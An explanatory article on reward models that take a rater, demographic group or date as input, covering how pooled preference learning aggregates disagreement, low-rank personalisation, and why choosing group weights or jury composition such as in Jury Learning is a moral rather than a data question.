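# Choosing the Raters, Group Weights and Date a Reward Model Uses in Deployment

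## Reward models that take a rater, a group or a date as input

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs. People read pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. Developers then train a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

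People disagree about what makes a response good, but a standard reward model is trained on all raters' judgments together and gives each response a single score, which doesn't show the disagreement. Researchers have built reward models with an extra input that specifies the person, demographic group or period whose judgment the model should predict. Such a model can give the same response a high score for one rater and a low score for another. Someone has to choose the raters, the mix of groups or the date before the model can be used.

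### From pairwise judgments to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 raters picked a, the best-fitting lead of a over b is about 1.

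Under the formula, the 73 to 27 split in the last example means that a is somewhat better and people choose with some random error. But the same split arises if 73 people firmly prefer a and 27 firmly prefer b. A pooled reward model, which learns from all raters' judgments with no record of who gave them or when, cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What pooling does with disagreement

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an audience in which 51% prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that does not distinguish between users can give the majority's answer every time, which leaves 49% of people unhappy, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

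In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the date. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

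Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out a short proof. At the best possible fit, nudging the score of any single response y up or down no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

where z runs over the candidate responses. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score, and vice versa. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that is free to give each response any score at all. No real reward model has either, so Borda describes what training tends towards and not exactly where it ends up.

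*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, a 2025 paper on voting rules for alignment, gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. On a ballot that gives two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets 7, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins because nobody puts it last, even though three of the five put blue first and would choose it over either rival. If green is removed from the ballot, blue beats red by three to two, so the result also depends on which other responses are in the comparison set.

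Borda also ignores how much people care, which matters when they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If four customers in five are well off, four comparisons in five go against the grant information. The data don't show how much the remaining fifth stand to lose, because a comparison records which response a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no deterministic learning procedure can, in general, recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

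The voting rule can change with how a developer handles the labels. Sometimes several raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Under this rule, the same five people would get blue. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems take a majority vote before reward learning. Xiao and colleagues add that in practice usually just one person labels each comparison, and that the trained model then ranks first any response that beats all the others in the recorded labels. This offers limited reassurance, because a single label depends on which rater happened to see the pair.

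No other rule would please everyone either. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. A third of the population ranks three responses 1, 2, 3, another third ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the last third ranks them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, so any ranking overrides a two-thirds majority on at least one pair. This is an instance of the aggregation problem, the problem of getting one decision from people who disagree when every way of doing so favours some of them. An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns several judgments into one result, such as a mean, a median or a vote. A pooled reward model has an aggregation rule built in, whether or not anybody chose it.

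Existing reward models match some groups' opinions better than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open-source reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups gave to 493 questions from Pew opinion surveys. The models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but much less in which groups they matched best. The rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67 across models, and the closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Answering multiple-choice survey questions is different from judging a chatbot's replies, so these results may not carry over. Elle also tried steering the models towards a target group by describing the group in the prompt, and found no evidence that this removed the bias. If a reward model is to represent a particular group, information about that group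 probably has to be included in training.

### Adding the extra input

A conditioned reward model does this. Where a pooled model computes r(x, y) from a prompt x and a response y, a conditioned one computes r(x, y, c), where c stands for a rater, a group or a date. The Bradley-Terry formula carries over unchanged:

P(a preferred to b, given c) = σ(r(x, a, c) − r(x, b, c))

The training data need one more column, which holds the value of c for each comparison. This is a small requirement for individual raters. As Barreto and colleagues point out, an anonymous rater ID is enough, and it only records information that already existed when the rater gave the judgment.

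A reward model can also represent disagreement by predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) discusses this method alongside conditioning in its review of the field. The method shows where people disagree without needing information about the raters, but without that information it can't show who holds which view.

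When c is an individual rater, the model needs some numerical description of that person. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the rater's past choices and feeds in alongside the response. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, object that this takes a lot of data per person. Their alternative, which Barreto's team proposed at around the same time, is to learn a small set of shared scoring functions, or reward bases, and to describe each rater by how much weight they put on each one. Writing V for the bases and w_n for the weights of rater n,

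r_n = w_n · V

If one basis tracked brevity and another formality, a rater who cares only about brevity would have all their weight on the first. In practice, training doesn't label the bases, and it is often hard to tell what they track. This design is called low-rank reward modelling because it describes all the differences between raters with a few numbers per rater. Adding a new rater takes little data, because the developer freezes the bases and fits only the new rater's weights. In experiments by Barreto's team, 30 comparisons were enough to fit these weights well, and the advantage over a pooled model grew as the raters became more varied.

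However, most of those raters were artificial, each a list of likes and dislikes over 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Two papers refine how the weights are fitted. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a good starting point, so that fitting takes less feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats each person's weights as uncertain estimates rather than fixed values. Neither refinement helps much if the weights don't capture how real people differ.

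In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (November 2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues split each rater's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, trained the model, and then set all the deviations to zero to see how much accuracy was lost. They used two public collections of real preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, with 200 raters and a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is well within the noise. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The shared part alone beat the off-the-shelf reward model by about three points on Community Alignment.

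The method can find personal differences when they are large. In an artificial population with opposed tastes, a rater's own reward function predicted 91% of their choices, against 52% for a single function fitted to everyone. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a preprocessing bug affected the higher accuracies published for LoRe. They caution that weaker preferences, or preferences the model encodes in some other way, could still exist. But so far the evidence that conditioning on individuals works is much stronger for simulated people than for real ones.

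When c is a demographic group, the model pools the judgments within each group and keeps the groups apart. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) built such a model in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* to judge whether social media posts are toxic. It takes as input both the rater's group and the group the post is about, because people often judge a post differently when it targets people like them. The model turns the post into a vector, adds a vector for each of these two groups, and computes the judgment from the sum. Ten rater groups and ten target groups therefore need 20 group-specific modules rather than one for each of the 100 pairings, which matters because some pairings make up only about 1% of the data. The developer needs to know which group each rater belongs to, but not who they are. The model scores people's posts, but the same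 construction could also be used for a chatbot's responses.

Other models take both the rater and the group as input, as the earlier system Jury Learning did. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) takes the text, the rater and the rater's demographics, and sends each case to sub-networks that can specialise in different groups. On a toxicity dataset with 17,172 raters, it had the lowest error in every demographic group. A fine-tuned language model did better on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, where demographics were only weakly related to how people rated. The usefulness of group membership as an input seems to depend on how much the groups differ on the question, which varies from task to task.

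When c is a date, the model can represent changes in people's opinions. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) writes the reward as r(x, y, t), with a separate reward function for each time step t. If a dataset covers several years and opinion shifts during that time, old and new judgments contradict each other, and a model without t has to treat the contradiction as labelling error. The paper's training method, NS-DPO, gives recent comparisons more weight in order to estimate only the present reward function.

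*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) accounts for changes over time by recruiting new raters. The developer learns the reward bases once, then recruits new people some years later and fits only their weights. The developer also keeps the old raters' weights and could in principle reuse them. Freedman demonstrates the method with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. This shows that the method can be carried out, but not how well bases learned today would fit the opinions of people decades from now.

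### One trained model, many reward functions

Barreto's team use a game to show what conditioning achieves. A player picks one of two responses, the game then draws a user at random, and the player scores a point if that user likes the choice. In the 51 to 49 case, the player's best strategy is to pick the majority's response every time, which wins 51% of rounds. If the player sees the user before choosing, and people's preferences are firm, the player wins every round. Similarly, a conditioned reward model can predict disagreement that looks like noise in a pooled model.

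Training produces a family of reward functions, one for each value of c. The model gives each response a single score, as any other reward model does, but only when c is fixed. The value of c, called the conditioning value, can be a particular rater, a mix of groups, a date, or some combination of these. With reward bases, it doesn't have to match a real person, since any list of weights defines a reward function, including the average of everybody's. Under the rules of the game, the player learns who the user is before choosing, but in deployment the value of c has to come from the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use, or from whoever set the model up beforehand.

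## Why the data cannot settle which values to use

An invented example shows how much can depend on the conditioning value. An online forum uses a conditioned model to predict what share of people would call a comment harmful, and it removes the comment if the share is above 0.5. The forum's users fall into three groups. For one comment, the model predicts that the share is 0.35 in group A, 0.60 in group B and 0.90 in group C. The groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the users. If the forum weights them by size, the combined share is

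0.6 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.48

and the comment stays up. If every group gets the same weight, the combined share is

(0.35 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 ≈ 0.617

and the forum removes the comment. The model and its predictions are the same in both calculations. Even if all three predictions are exactly right, they don't tell the forum which weights to use.

The general argument has four premises:

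1. On some outputs, the predicted judgments differ from one conditioning value to another.
2. The system must still produce one output.
3. Predictive accuracy doesn't pick the conditioning value, because a model can predict every group equally well.
4. Picking a value decides whose judgment prevails, so it needs a moral or political reason.

If all four premises are true, more rating data can't settle which raters, weights or date to use. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works on how AI systems can represent disagreement, makes the same distinction between finding out what people believe and deciding what a system should do about it. But each premise faces a serious objection, and the last one needs a qualification.

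### How often judgments differ

The choice of weights matters only when the groups fall on different sides of the threshold, and for many outputs they don't. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. If all three groups in the forum example were above 0.5, the comment would come down under any weights, and if all three were below, it would stay up.

How often that happens depends on the task. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how each rater would judge a comment's toxicity and lets a deployer choose which raters decide. The dataset has about 107,000 social media comments, each scored by five raters from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, raters disagree 35.9% of the time. When content moderators chose the raters, about 14% of the model's decisions changed,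 mostly on the more divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose outcome changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

Raters' demographic groups account for only part of this disagreement. When predicting individual scores, a pooled model was off by 0.90 points on average, a version given each rater's groups but not their identity by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61. Identifying the rater therefore helped much more than identifying their groups. Eldagla and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no gain from modelling individuals' preferences between chatbot responses. The methods differ, but people may also disagree more predictably about what is toxic than about which of two replies is better. If so, the choice of raters matters a lot for a moderation system but much less for ordinary chatbot conversations.

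Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can predict disagreement between groups that in fact answer alike, which amplifies stereotypes. If group C's 0.90 came from a stereotype, the forum would be giving weight to an opinion that nobody holds. A model's average prediction can be right even when its predictions for each group are wrong. In a hypothetical case from the survey, two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The average is correct at 0.5, but the prediction for each group is off by 0.6. A deployer therefore has to compare the predictions for each group with that group's real judgments before treating a difference as a disagreement.

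Data will often reduce the number of contested outputs. But the premise holds as long as some remain contested, and those are the outputs for which a deployer would want a conditioned model.

### Giving each user a different output

Personalisation is the most appealing way around the argument, because a system that adapts to each user can give people who disagree the outputs they each prefer. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built such a system, in which a language model compares possible responses on a set of detailed attributes and needs only a few examples to adapt to a user's preferences. This is an adequate reply to the argument for the length or tone of an answer, because one person can read a short answer and another a long one without either affecting the other.

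However, some outputs can't vary by user. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions that affect several people at once, such as who receives a donated kidney or how a charity distributes food. A kidney goes to one patient, whatever the other patients prefer. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which share the road with people who never chose the cars' settings.

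The forum comment is an easier case if the harm comes from reading it, because the forum could hide it from just the users who would call it harmful. But if the comment gives the home address of someone in group C, hiding it from her doesn't protect her from the people who can still see it.

A private conversation can harm outsiders in the same way. A user might ask a chatbot to help write a message that humiliates a colleague. The user may prefer the cruellest draft, and a system that conditions only on the user gives the colleague's judgment a weight of zero. So a personalised system needs some limits that hold whatever the user prefers. Wu and Bodhwani accept that a system need not follow every preference, but they ask developers to report who sets the limits and whether the limits restrict some populations more than others. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats setting such limits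 as a distinct problem, which it calls collective consent. People jointly rule out the options that nobody could defend and leave the rest open. Individuals would keep most choices, but everyone would be subject to the same limits, and people disagree about what those should be.

Personalisation also fails for users about whom the system knows nothing. Wu and Bodhwani describe an assistant that starts from the preferences of a population or group and updates them as it learns about the person. Its first responses to a new user therefore reflect the preferences of whichever population or group the developer picked. Even when the system has some data about each user, giving each one a separate policy may not be best for them. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* compares three arrangements in simulated robot locomotion: one policy for everyone, one for each user, and a small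 number of policies, each shared by users with similar preferences. When feedback was sparse and noisy, the third arrangement gave higher overall welfare than the other two.

Personalisation also does not fully remove the leanings a model already has. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adapted models to descriptions of people's values. This improved results for every kind of user, but the models still matched prosocial values better than self-enhancement values.

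A chatbot can also present several views in one answer. This often works well for contested questions, but it doesn't help the forum, which has to keep the comment or remove it. Presenting several views also requires a list of those worth including. Wu and Bodhwani describe two measures for such answers. Coverage is the proportion of the views on the list that the answer includes, and validity is the proportion of the views in the answer that are on the list. Both measures depend on who proposed the views on the list and who judged them defensible.

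Where personalisation works, it is still a choice of conditioning value, because the deployer has set c to the current user. There is usually a good reason for this choice, since the person who will read an answer has the strongest claim to decide its tone. That reason comes from people's right to decide things that mainly affect themselves, rather than from the rating data.

### Sampling from the judgments

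A lottery is another way to avoid always siding with the same people. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes an aim called distributional pluralism, under which a system gives each answer as often as people in a target population would. If x is the question and y an answer,

P_model(y | x) ≈ P_population(y | x)

Under this approach, the forum would no longer compare 0.48 with a threshold. It would remove the comment with a probability of 48%.

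But a lottery needs odds, and the figure of 48% comes from weighting the groups by size. With equal weights, the probability of removal would be 61.7%. Wu and Bodhwani write the population's distribution as a sum over groups,

P(y | x) = Σ_g w_g · P(y | x, g)

where w_g is the weight of group g. Sampling changes what the system does with the left-hand side, but it needs the same weights on the right. Drawing a person at random doesn't avoid them either, because each group's weight is then its share of the pool from which the person comes. The deployer still has to decide whether that pool is the forum's users, the people the comment is about, or the adult population of some country.

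Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the connection between lotteries and weights precise for random dictatorship, a procedure that draws one person and follows that person's preferences. They assume that each person n's benefit from an outcome is a weighted sum of the outcome's features, with weights θ_n. They summarise a model's behaviour in a vector ψ, its impact, which measures how much of each feature the model's choices deliver compared with choosing at random. Person n's expected benefit is θ_n · ψ.

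Let ψ_n be the impact of the model that person n would like best. If the lottery draws person n with probability w_n, its expected impact is

ψ_lottery = Σ_n w_n · ψ_n

The set of achievable impacts is convex, meaning a weighted average of achievable impacts is also achievable. So there is a single model whose impact equals ψ_lottery, or comes arbitrarily close to it, and which gives every person the same expected benefit as the lottery. In expectation, drawing people with odds w is the same as deploying one model with w built in. The proof depends on the assumption about benefits and covers only averages, so a single unlucky draw could still be much worse for someone than the equivalent model.

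Lotteries have advantages. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under random dictatorship nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, and a population in full agreement gets what it wants. But a forum that used a lottery would treat two almost identical comments differently, with no reason it could give the people who wrote them. A lottery is also a poor way to decide whether to allow dangerous outputs. If 2% of people thought a chatbot should explain how to make a poison, few of the other 98% would accept that it should do so in 2% of conversations. Whether to use a lottery therefore depends on fairness, incentives and risk, as does the choice of any other set of weights.

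### Accuracy and the validation set

In many conditioned models, the weights come in only after training. The toxicity model that Gupta and colleagues built is a clear example. Let f(y | x, a, t) be the predicted probability that a rater from group a gives label y to a post x about group t. To reach a decision, the deployer picks the label y with the highest value of

Σ_a π(a, t) · f(y | x, a, t)

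where π(a, t) is the weight of rater group a for posts about group t, and the weights for each t add up to 1. Training adjusts f to match the label that each rater actually gave. Because π doesn't appear in the training loss, the loss is the same for every possible set of weights and can't favour one over another. One forum could give all the weight to the targeted group and another could weight all groups equally, and both could use the same trained model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that which viewpoint to prioritise "remains a task-specific normative choice".

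Results from Gordon and colleagues show that a model can predict different groups about equally well. The conditioned model's average error was 0.57 points for Hispanic raters, 0.60 for White raters, 0.62 for Asian raters and 0.65 for Black raters, while the pooled model's errors ranged from 0.83 for Asian raters to 1.12 for Black raters. Conditioning removed most of the gap between groups, which is a good reason to use a conditioned model but not a reason to follow one group over another. The slightly lower error for Hispanic raters doesn't justify putting them in charge of moderation, since a group can be easy to predict simply because its members give the same score to everything.

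Validation data can't settle the choice of weights. A developer could try several sets and keep the one whose decisions best match judgments that the model didn't see in training, but the result would depend on the mix of raters the developer recruited to make those judgments. Suppose the forum's validation set consists of judgments on the one comment in the example. If 60% of its raters are from group A, 30% from B and 10% from C, then 52% of the judgments are "not harmful", and weights that keep the comment up match more of them. If the three groups supply equal numbers of raters, 61.7% of the judgments are "harmful", and weights that remove the comment match more of them.

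Raters' judgments can also change over time, so a validation set from ten years ago may favour different decisions from one collected today. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat a benchmark score as a measure of agreement with a specified population under specified conditions. Gupta and colleagues, for example, calculated all their published scores with the whole weight on raters from the group that the post is about. They state this and give reasons for it, but calculating scores this way presupposes one answer to the question of how to weight the groups.

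Raters are also seldom representative of the public. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models trained with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, wealthier and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious people less well. Elle found a different bias in open-source reward models, so the direction probably varies with the model and the measure.

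Even with a perfectly representative test set, a developer has to decide how to combine the errors. Counting every judgment equally favours large groups, counting every group equally gives small ones more influence, and looking only at the worst-served group ignores the rest. Wu and Bodhwani hold that none of these is correct for every purpose. If two models make their errors on different groups, which one is more accurate may depend on the group weights.

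Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that what makes a rating valid depends on the raters' role. Raters might apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Checking raters against answers the designers wrote makes sense in the first role but defeats the purpose of the third. High agreement among raters is a good sign if they are all looking for the same fact, but there is no reason to expect it from representatives of a divided public.

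Coyne cites InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI described in 2022, as an example of raters extending the designers' judgment. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when screening raters, they marked down applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A high validation score against such raters' labels would mainly show that a model agrees with OpenAI's researchers.

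### What kind of reason can pick a value

Some reasons for following one person's judgment over another's are about knowledge rather than morality or politics. If two radiologists disagree about a series of scans, and biopsies later show who was right, we can use their track records to decide whose judgment to follow. Coyne puts questions like the correct dose of a medicine in this category. These questions have a standard independent of what any rater thinks, so we can use data about it to choose the raters. The fourth premise therefore holds only for questions without such a standard.

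It isn't always obvious which questions evidence can settle. Gupta and colleagues justify giving extra weight to the targeted group partly by arguing that its members often have the strongest basis for judging harm. This resembles the case for trusting the radiologist whose readings are more often confirmed by biopsy, but no such test can show whether a comment was harmful. That depends on whether "harmful" means hurtful to the people the comment is about, offensive to an average reader, or against the forum's rules. Choosing a meaning is a decision about whose interests the rule should protect. Once the forum has made that decision, evidence can help it find the people who are best at recognising harm in that sense.

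A deployer might also argue that it doesn't choose the weights because the law or the product's purpose determines them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) develops the legal version of this argument. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, with a legal duty to act in other people's best interests. Trustees often serve several people whose interests conflict, and the law already has rules for this, including a duty of impartiality. The paper proposes using such rules to guide how an AI system in the same position combines its clients' interests. A developer who follows them doesn't have to invent a theory of fairness, and a court can check the result.

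But the duty of impartiality exists because judges and legislators decided that trustees ought to treat people impartially, so a developer who relies on it is relying on their moral and political reasons. The developer also has to decide whether this is the right body of law to apply, which is harder for a forum with users in 40 countries than for a trust. The law also leaves a lot open, since it may prohibit threats without specifying how to weigh three groups' opinions of an insulting joke. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* itself reports the researcher Seth Baum's argument that choosing a rule for combining people's views is necessarily a moral choice by the system's designer.

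A product's purpose can also justify weights. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a community that exists to support LGBTQ+ people, which may want to give more weight to LGBTQ+ raters. That seems reasonable because the purpose is good and the people it serves have a special stake in the outcome. Coyne argues that a company's property rights entitle it to decide matters of style, such as whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, without consulting anyone. A property right is also a moral and political reason, and it is a weaker one when other people have more at stake. Coyne recommends giving the public a binding say on whether a chatbot should take a position on who won a disputed election.

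Voting on the weights doesn't solve the problem either. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, draws on Baum's work to argue that voting and similar procedures seem unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them. Before a vote on how much groups A, B and C should count, someone has to choose who votes and how to count the votes.

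Delegation can still improve a decision. People have more reason to accept weights that a legislature approved after public debate than weights that one engineer picked alone. But delegation can also hide who made the choice. Gordon and colleagues worry that platforms could use a panel of simulated raters to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for moderation decisions. Coyne uses the term "responsibility laundering" for cases in which a company presents its raters as independent while keeping much of the control. The forum would mislead the comment's critics if it told them that its users had decided to keep the comment. The users supplied the judgments, but the forum chose to weight the groups by size, and with equal weights the same judgments would have removed the comment.

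## Jury composition: which people are consulted

Jury composition is the list of people, or of seats reserved for kinds of people, whose predicted judgments decide an output. A group weight, by contrast, multiplies a group's average judgment. If a model predicts that 35% of group A would call the forum's comment harmful, the weight multiplies that 35%. A seat reserved for group A goes to one rater from the group, and the model predicts whether that rater would call the comment harmful.

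Suppose the forum sets up a jury of 12 roughly in proportion to its users, with seven seats for group A, four for group B and one for group C. On average, such a jury casts

7 × 0.35 + 4 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.90 = 5.75

votes for "harmful". That is 48% of the 12 votes, the same as the average weighted by group size. But juries with this composition differ from one another, because each seats different members of the three groups. If the forum draws the members at random, about 32% of juries cast at least seven votes for "harmful" and another 24% split six to six. The weighted average contains no trace of this.

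### How Jury Learning reaches a verdict

Gordon and colleagues introduced this way of choosing raters. Their system judges a comment in four steps:

1. It predicts the toxicity score, from 0 to 4, that every rater in the dataset would give the comment.
2. The deployer describes who should hold each seat. A description can be broad, such as "a woman", or narrow, such as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman", and it can also name one rater.
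3. The system draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit the descriptions, and averages the predicted scores within each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

The model predicts ratings much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like. It represents the comment, the rater and the rater's groups as separate lists of numbers and learns how they interact. The group information helps when a rater has scored few comments, and the rater's own list records how that person differs from the rest of the group. A streaming service can use other customers' ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated a new comment yet, so the model has to rely on the comment's text.

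A jury has twelve seats by default, a number borrowed from American courts, but it can be any size the dataset can fill. Its composition can also depend on the comment. In one of the paper's examples, six seats stay fixed and the other six go to women if the comment contains "#metoo" or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm".

Taking the median stops an unusual jury from deciding the outcome. It also protects the verdict from bad predictions about a few jurors, though not from an error that affects most of them. Gordon and colleagues tested the verdicts on 550 comments that ten real raters had scored. The system's prediction of the ten raters' average was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard classifier.

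Taking the median also makes jury composition work more like group weights than it first appears. The average score of a randomly drawn jury centres on a weighted average of the groups' mean scores, with each group's weight equal to its share of the seats. The median of 100 such juries is usually close to that weighted average, so reserving four of the 12 seats for a group changes the final score about as much as giving the group a weight of one third. Disagreement within the group still affects the spread of the 100 results, which the deployer can inspect, but mostly cancels out in the final score.

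### The smallest change that reverses a verdict

The system can also search for a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that would have reached the opposite verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats that group k has now, p*_k the number it would have in the new jury, and s_k its predicted score. For a comment that the current jury finds not toxic, the search solves

minimise Σ_k (p_k − p*_k)²

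subject to Σ_k p*_k = 12 and (1/12) Σ_k p*_k · s_k > 1

In an invented example, a jury has ten seats for group X, whose predicted score is 0.7, and two for group Y, whose predicted score is 1.7. The average is 0.87, so the comment stays up. Moving one seat from X to Y raises the average to 0.95, and moving a second raises it to 1.03, which is enough to remove the comment. The counterfactual jury therefore has eight members from X and four from Y.

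A deployer can use this search to find comments whose outcome depends on one or two seats and review them more closely. The search can't show which of the two juries is better. It counts taking a seat from any group as the same size of change, but because it squares the differences, it counts taking two seats from one group as a larger change than taking one seat from each of two groups.

### The juries that moderators chose

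Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design a jury for an imaginary social media platform. Each moderator saw a sample of comments and then filled 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. Two used the "Other" category to mean "anyone", which left 16 juries to analyse.

The researchers compared these juries with the raters who labeled the training data, who act as an implicit jury for a standard classifier. The implicit jury was 74% White. The non-White share of the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as high, or about three-quarters. This is well above the non-White share of the US population, so the moderators did more than correct an unrepresentative dataset.

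Their juries also had 31.5 times as many non-binary members. The ratio is so high because the dataset has very few non-binary raters. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) counted 23 in a sample of 5,002 raters from the same data. A deployer who reserves several seats for non-binary jurors is therefore consulting the same few people repeatedly. For some combinations of race, gender and politics, the moderators asked for more jurors than the dataset contained, so Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the seat descriptions.

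These juries reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, but some of the reversals may come from a better model rather than the choice of jurors. The standard classifier learned from pooled labels, while Jury Learning predicts individual raters' labels and does so more accurately. Running Jury Learning with the dataset's own mix of raters would separate the two effects.

Thirteen of the 16 moderators wanted diversity or equal representation on their juries, and ten gave priority to the groups that the sample comments targeted. To explain why some groups should have more say, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge and six mentioned a history of marginalisation. Three considered whether a group would label as toxic what other groups find toxic, which is close to choosing jurors for their likely verdicts.

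These reasons can lead to different juries for the same comment. If a comment mocks evangelical Christians in the United States, someone who wants equal representation would use the same jury as for any other comment, while someone who gives priority to the targeted group would add evangelicals. Someone concerned with a history of marginalisation might instead add members of smaller religions. Equal representation can also mean either the same number of seats for every group or seats in proportion to population.

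The study can't show that the moderators chose the right juries, because it had no independent standard for who should decide. The system did represent the jurors they picked fairly well. Its predictions for those jurors were off by 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. The moderators were also a narrow group, as all were under 35 and 12 of the 18 were White. The form may have influenced their choices too. It listed seven racial categories beside 12 empty seats, and the average jury included 5.7 of the seven.

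### Why courts want mixed juries

Courts have argued about jury composition for much longer. The legal scholar Jeffrey Abramson explains in *Second-Order Diversity Revisited* (2014) that US law requires only that the pool of potential jurors be a fair cross-section of the community. The Supreme Court has rejected the idea that each jury must mirror the population, and courts may not use race-conscious methods to make it do so. A jury with seats reserved by race, as in the moderators' designs, would be unlawful in a US court.

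Abramson's main opponent is Heather Gerken, another legal scholar, who argues that differences between juries are good. In her example, a state is 35% Black. If every jury mirrored the state, each would have three or four Black members, who could always be outvoted. Under random selection, about 8% of juries have seven or more Black members, so the minority sometimes has the power to decide. Abramson prefers diversity within each jury, because people from different backgrounds who argue a case together can change each other's minds.

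Neither argument applies to a simulated jury. Simulated jurors never talk to each other, so they can't learn from a mixed panel. Even if a deployer filled the seats at random, taking the median of 100 juries would discard the unusual ones that Gerken values. The case for a mixed simulated jury needs other grounds, such as fairness to the people affected or the jurors' knowledge of the subject.

Abramson also reports two objections to reserving seats. People differ in too many ways for anyone to say which differences deserve a seat, and jurors who hold a seat as members of a group may think their job is to speak for it rather than judge impartially. The second objection doesn't apply to simulated jurors, because their predicted scores don't depend on the seat's label. The first still applies in full, since the moderators' form had no seats for age, religion or disability, and adding them would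 have left too few seats for all the groups.

### How much a group label tells us about a juror

Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy, an idea that goes back to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example that White raters may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every White rater. Jury Learning avoids the crudest version of this mistake by modelling individuals and showing where each juror stands within their group. But a deployer who reserves a seat for a group usually hopes that the juror who fills it will reflect some of the group's view.

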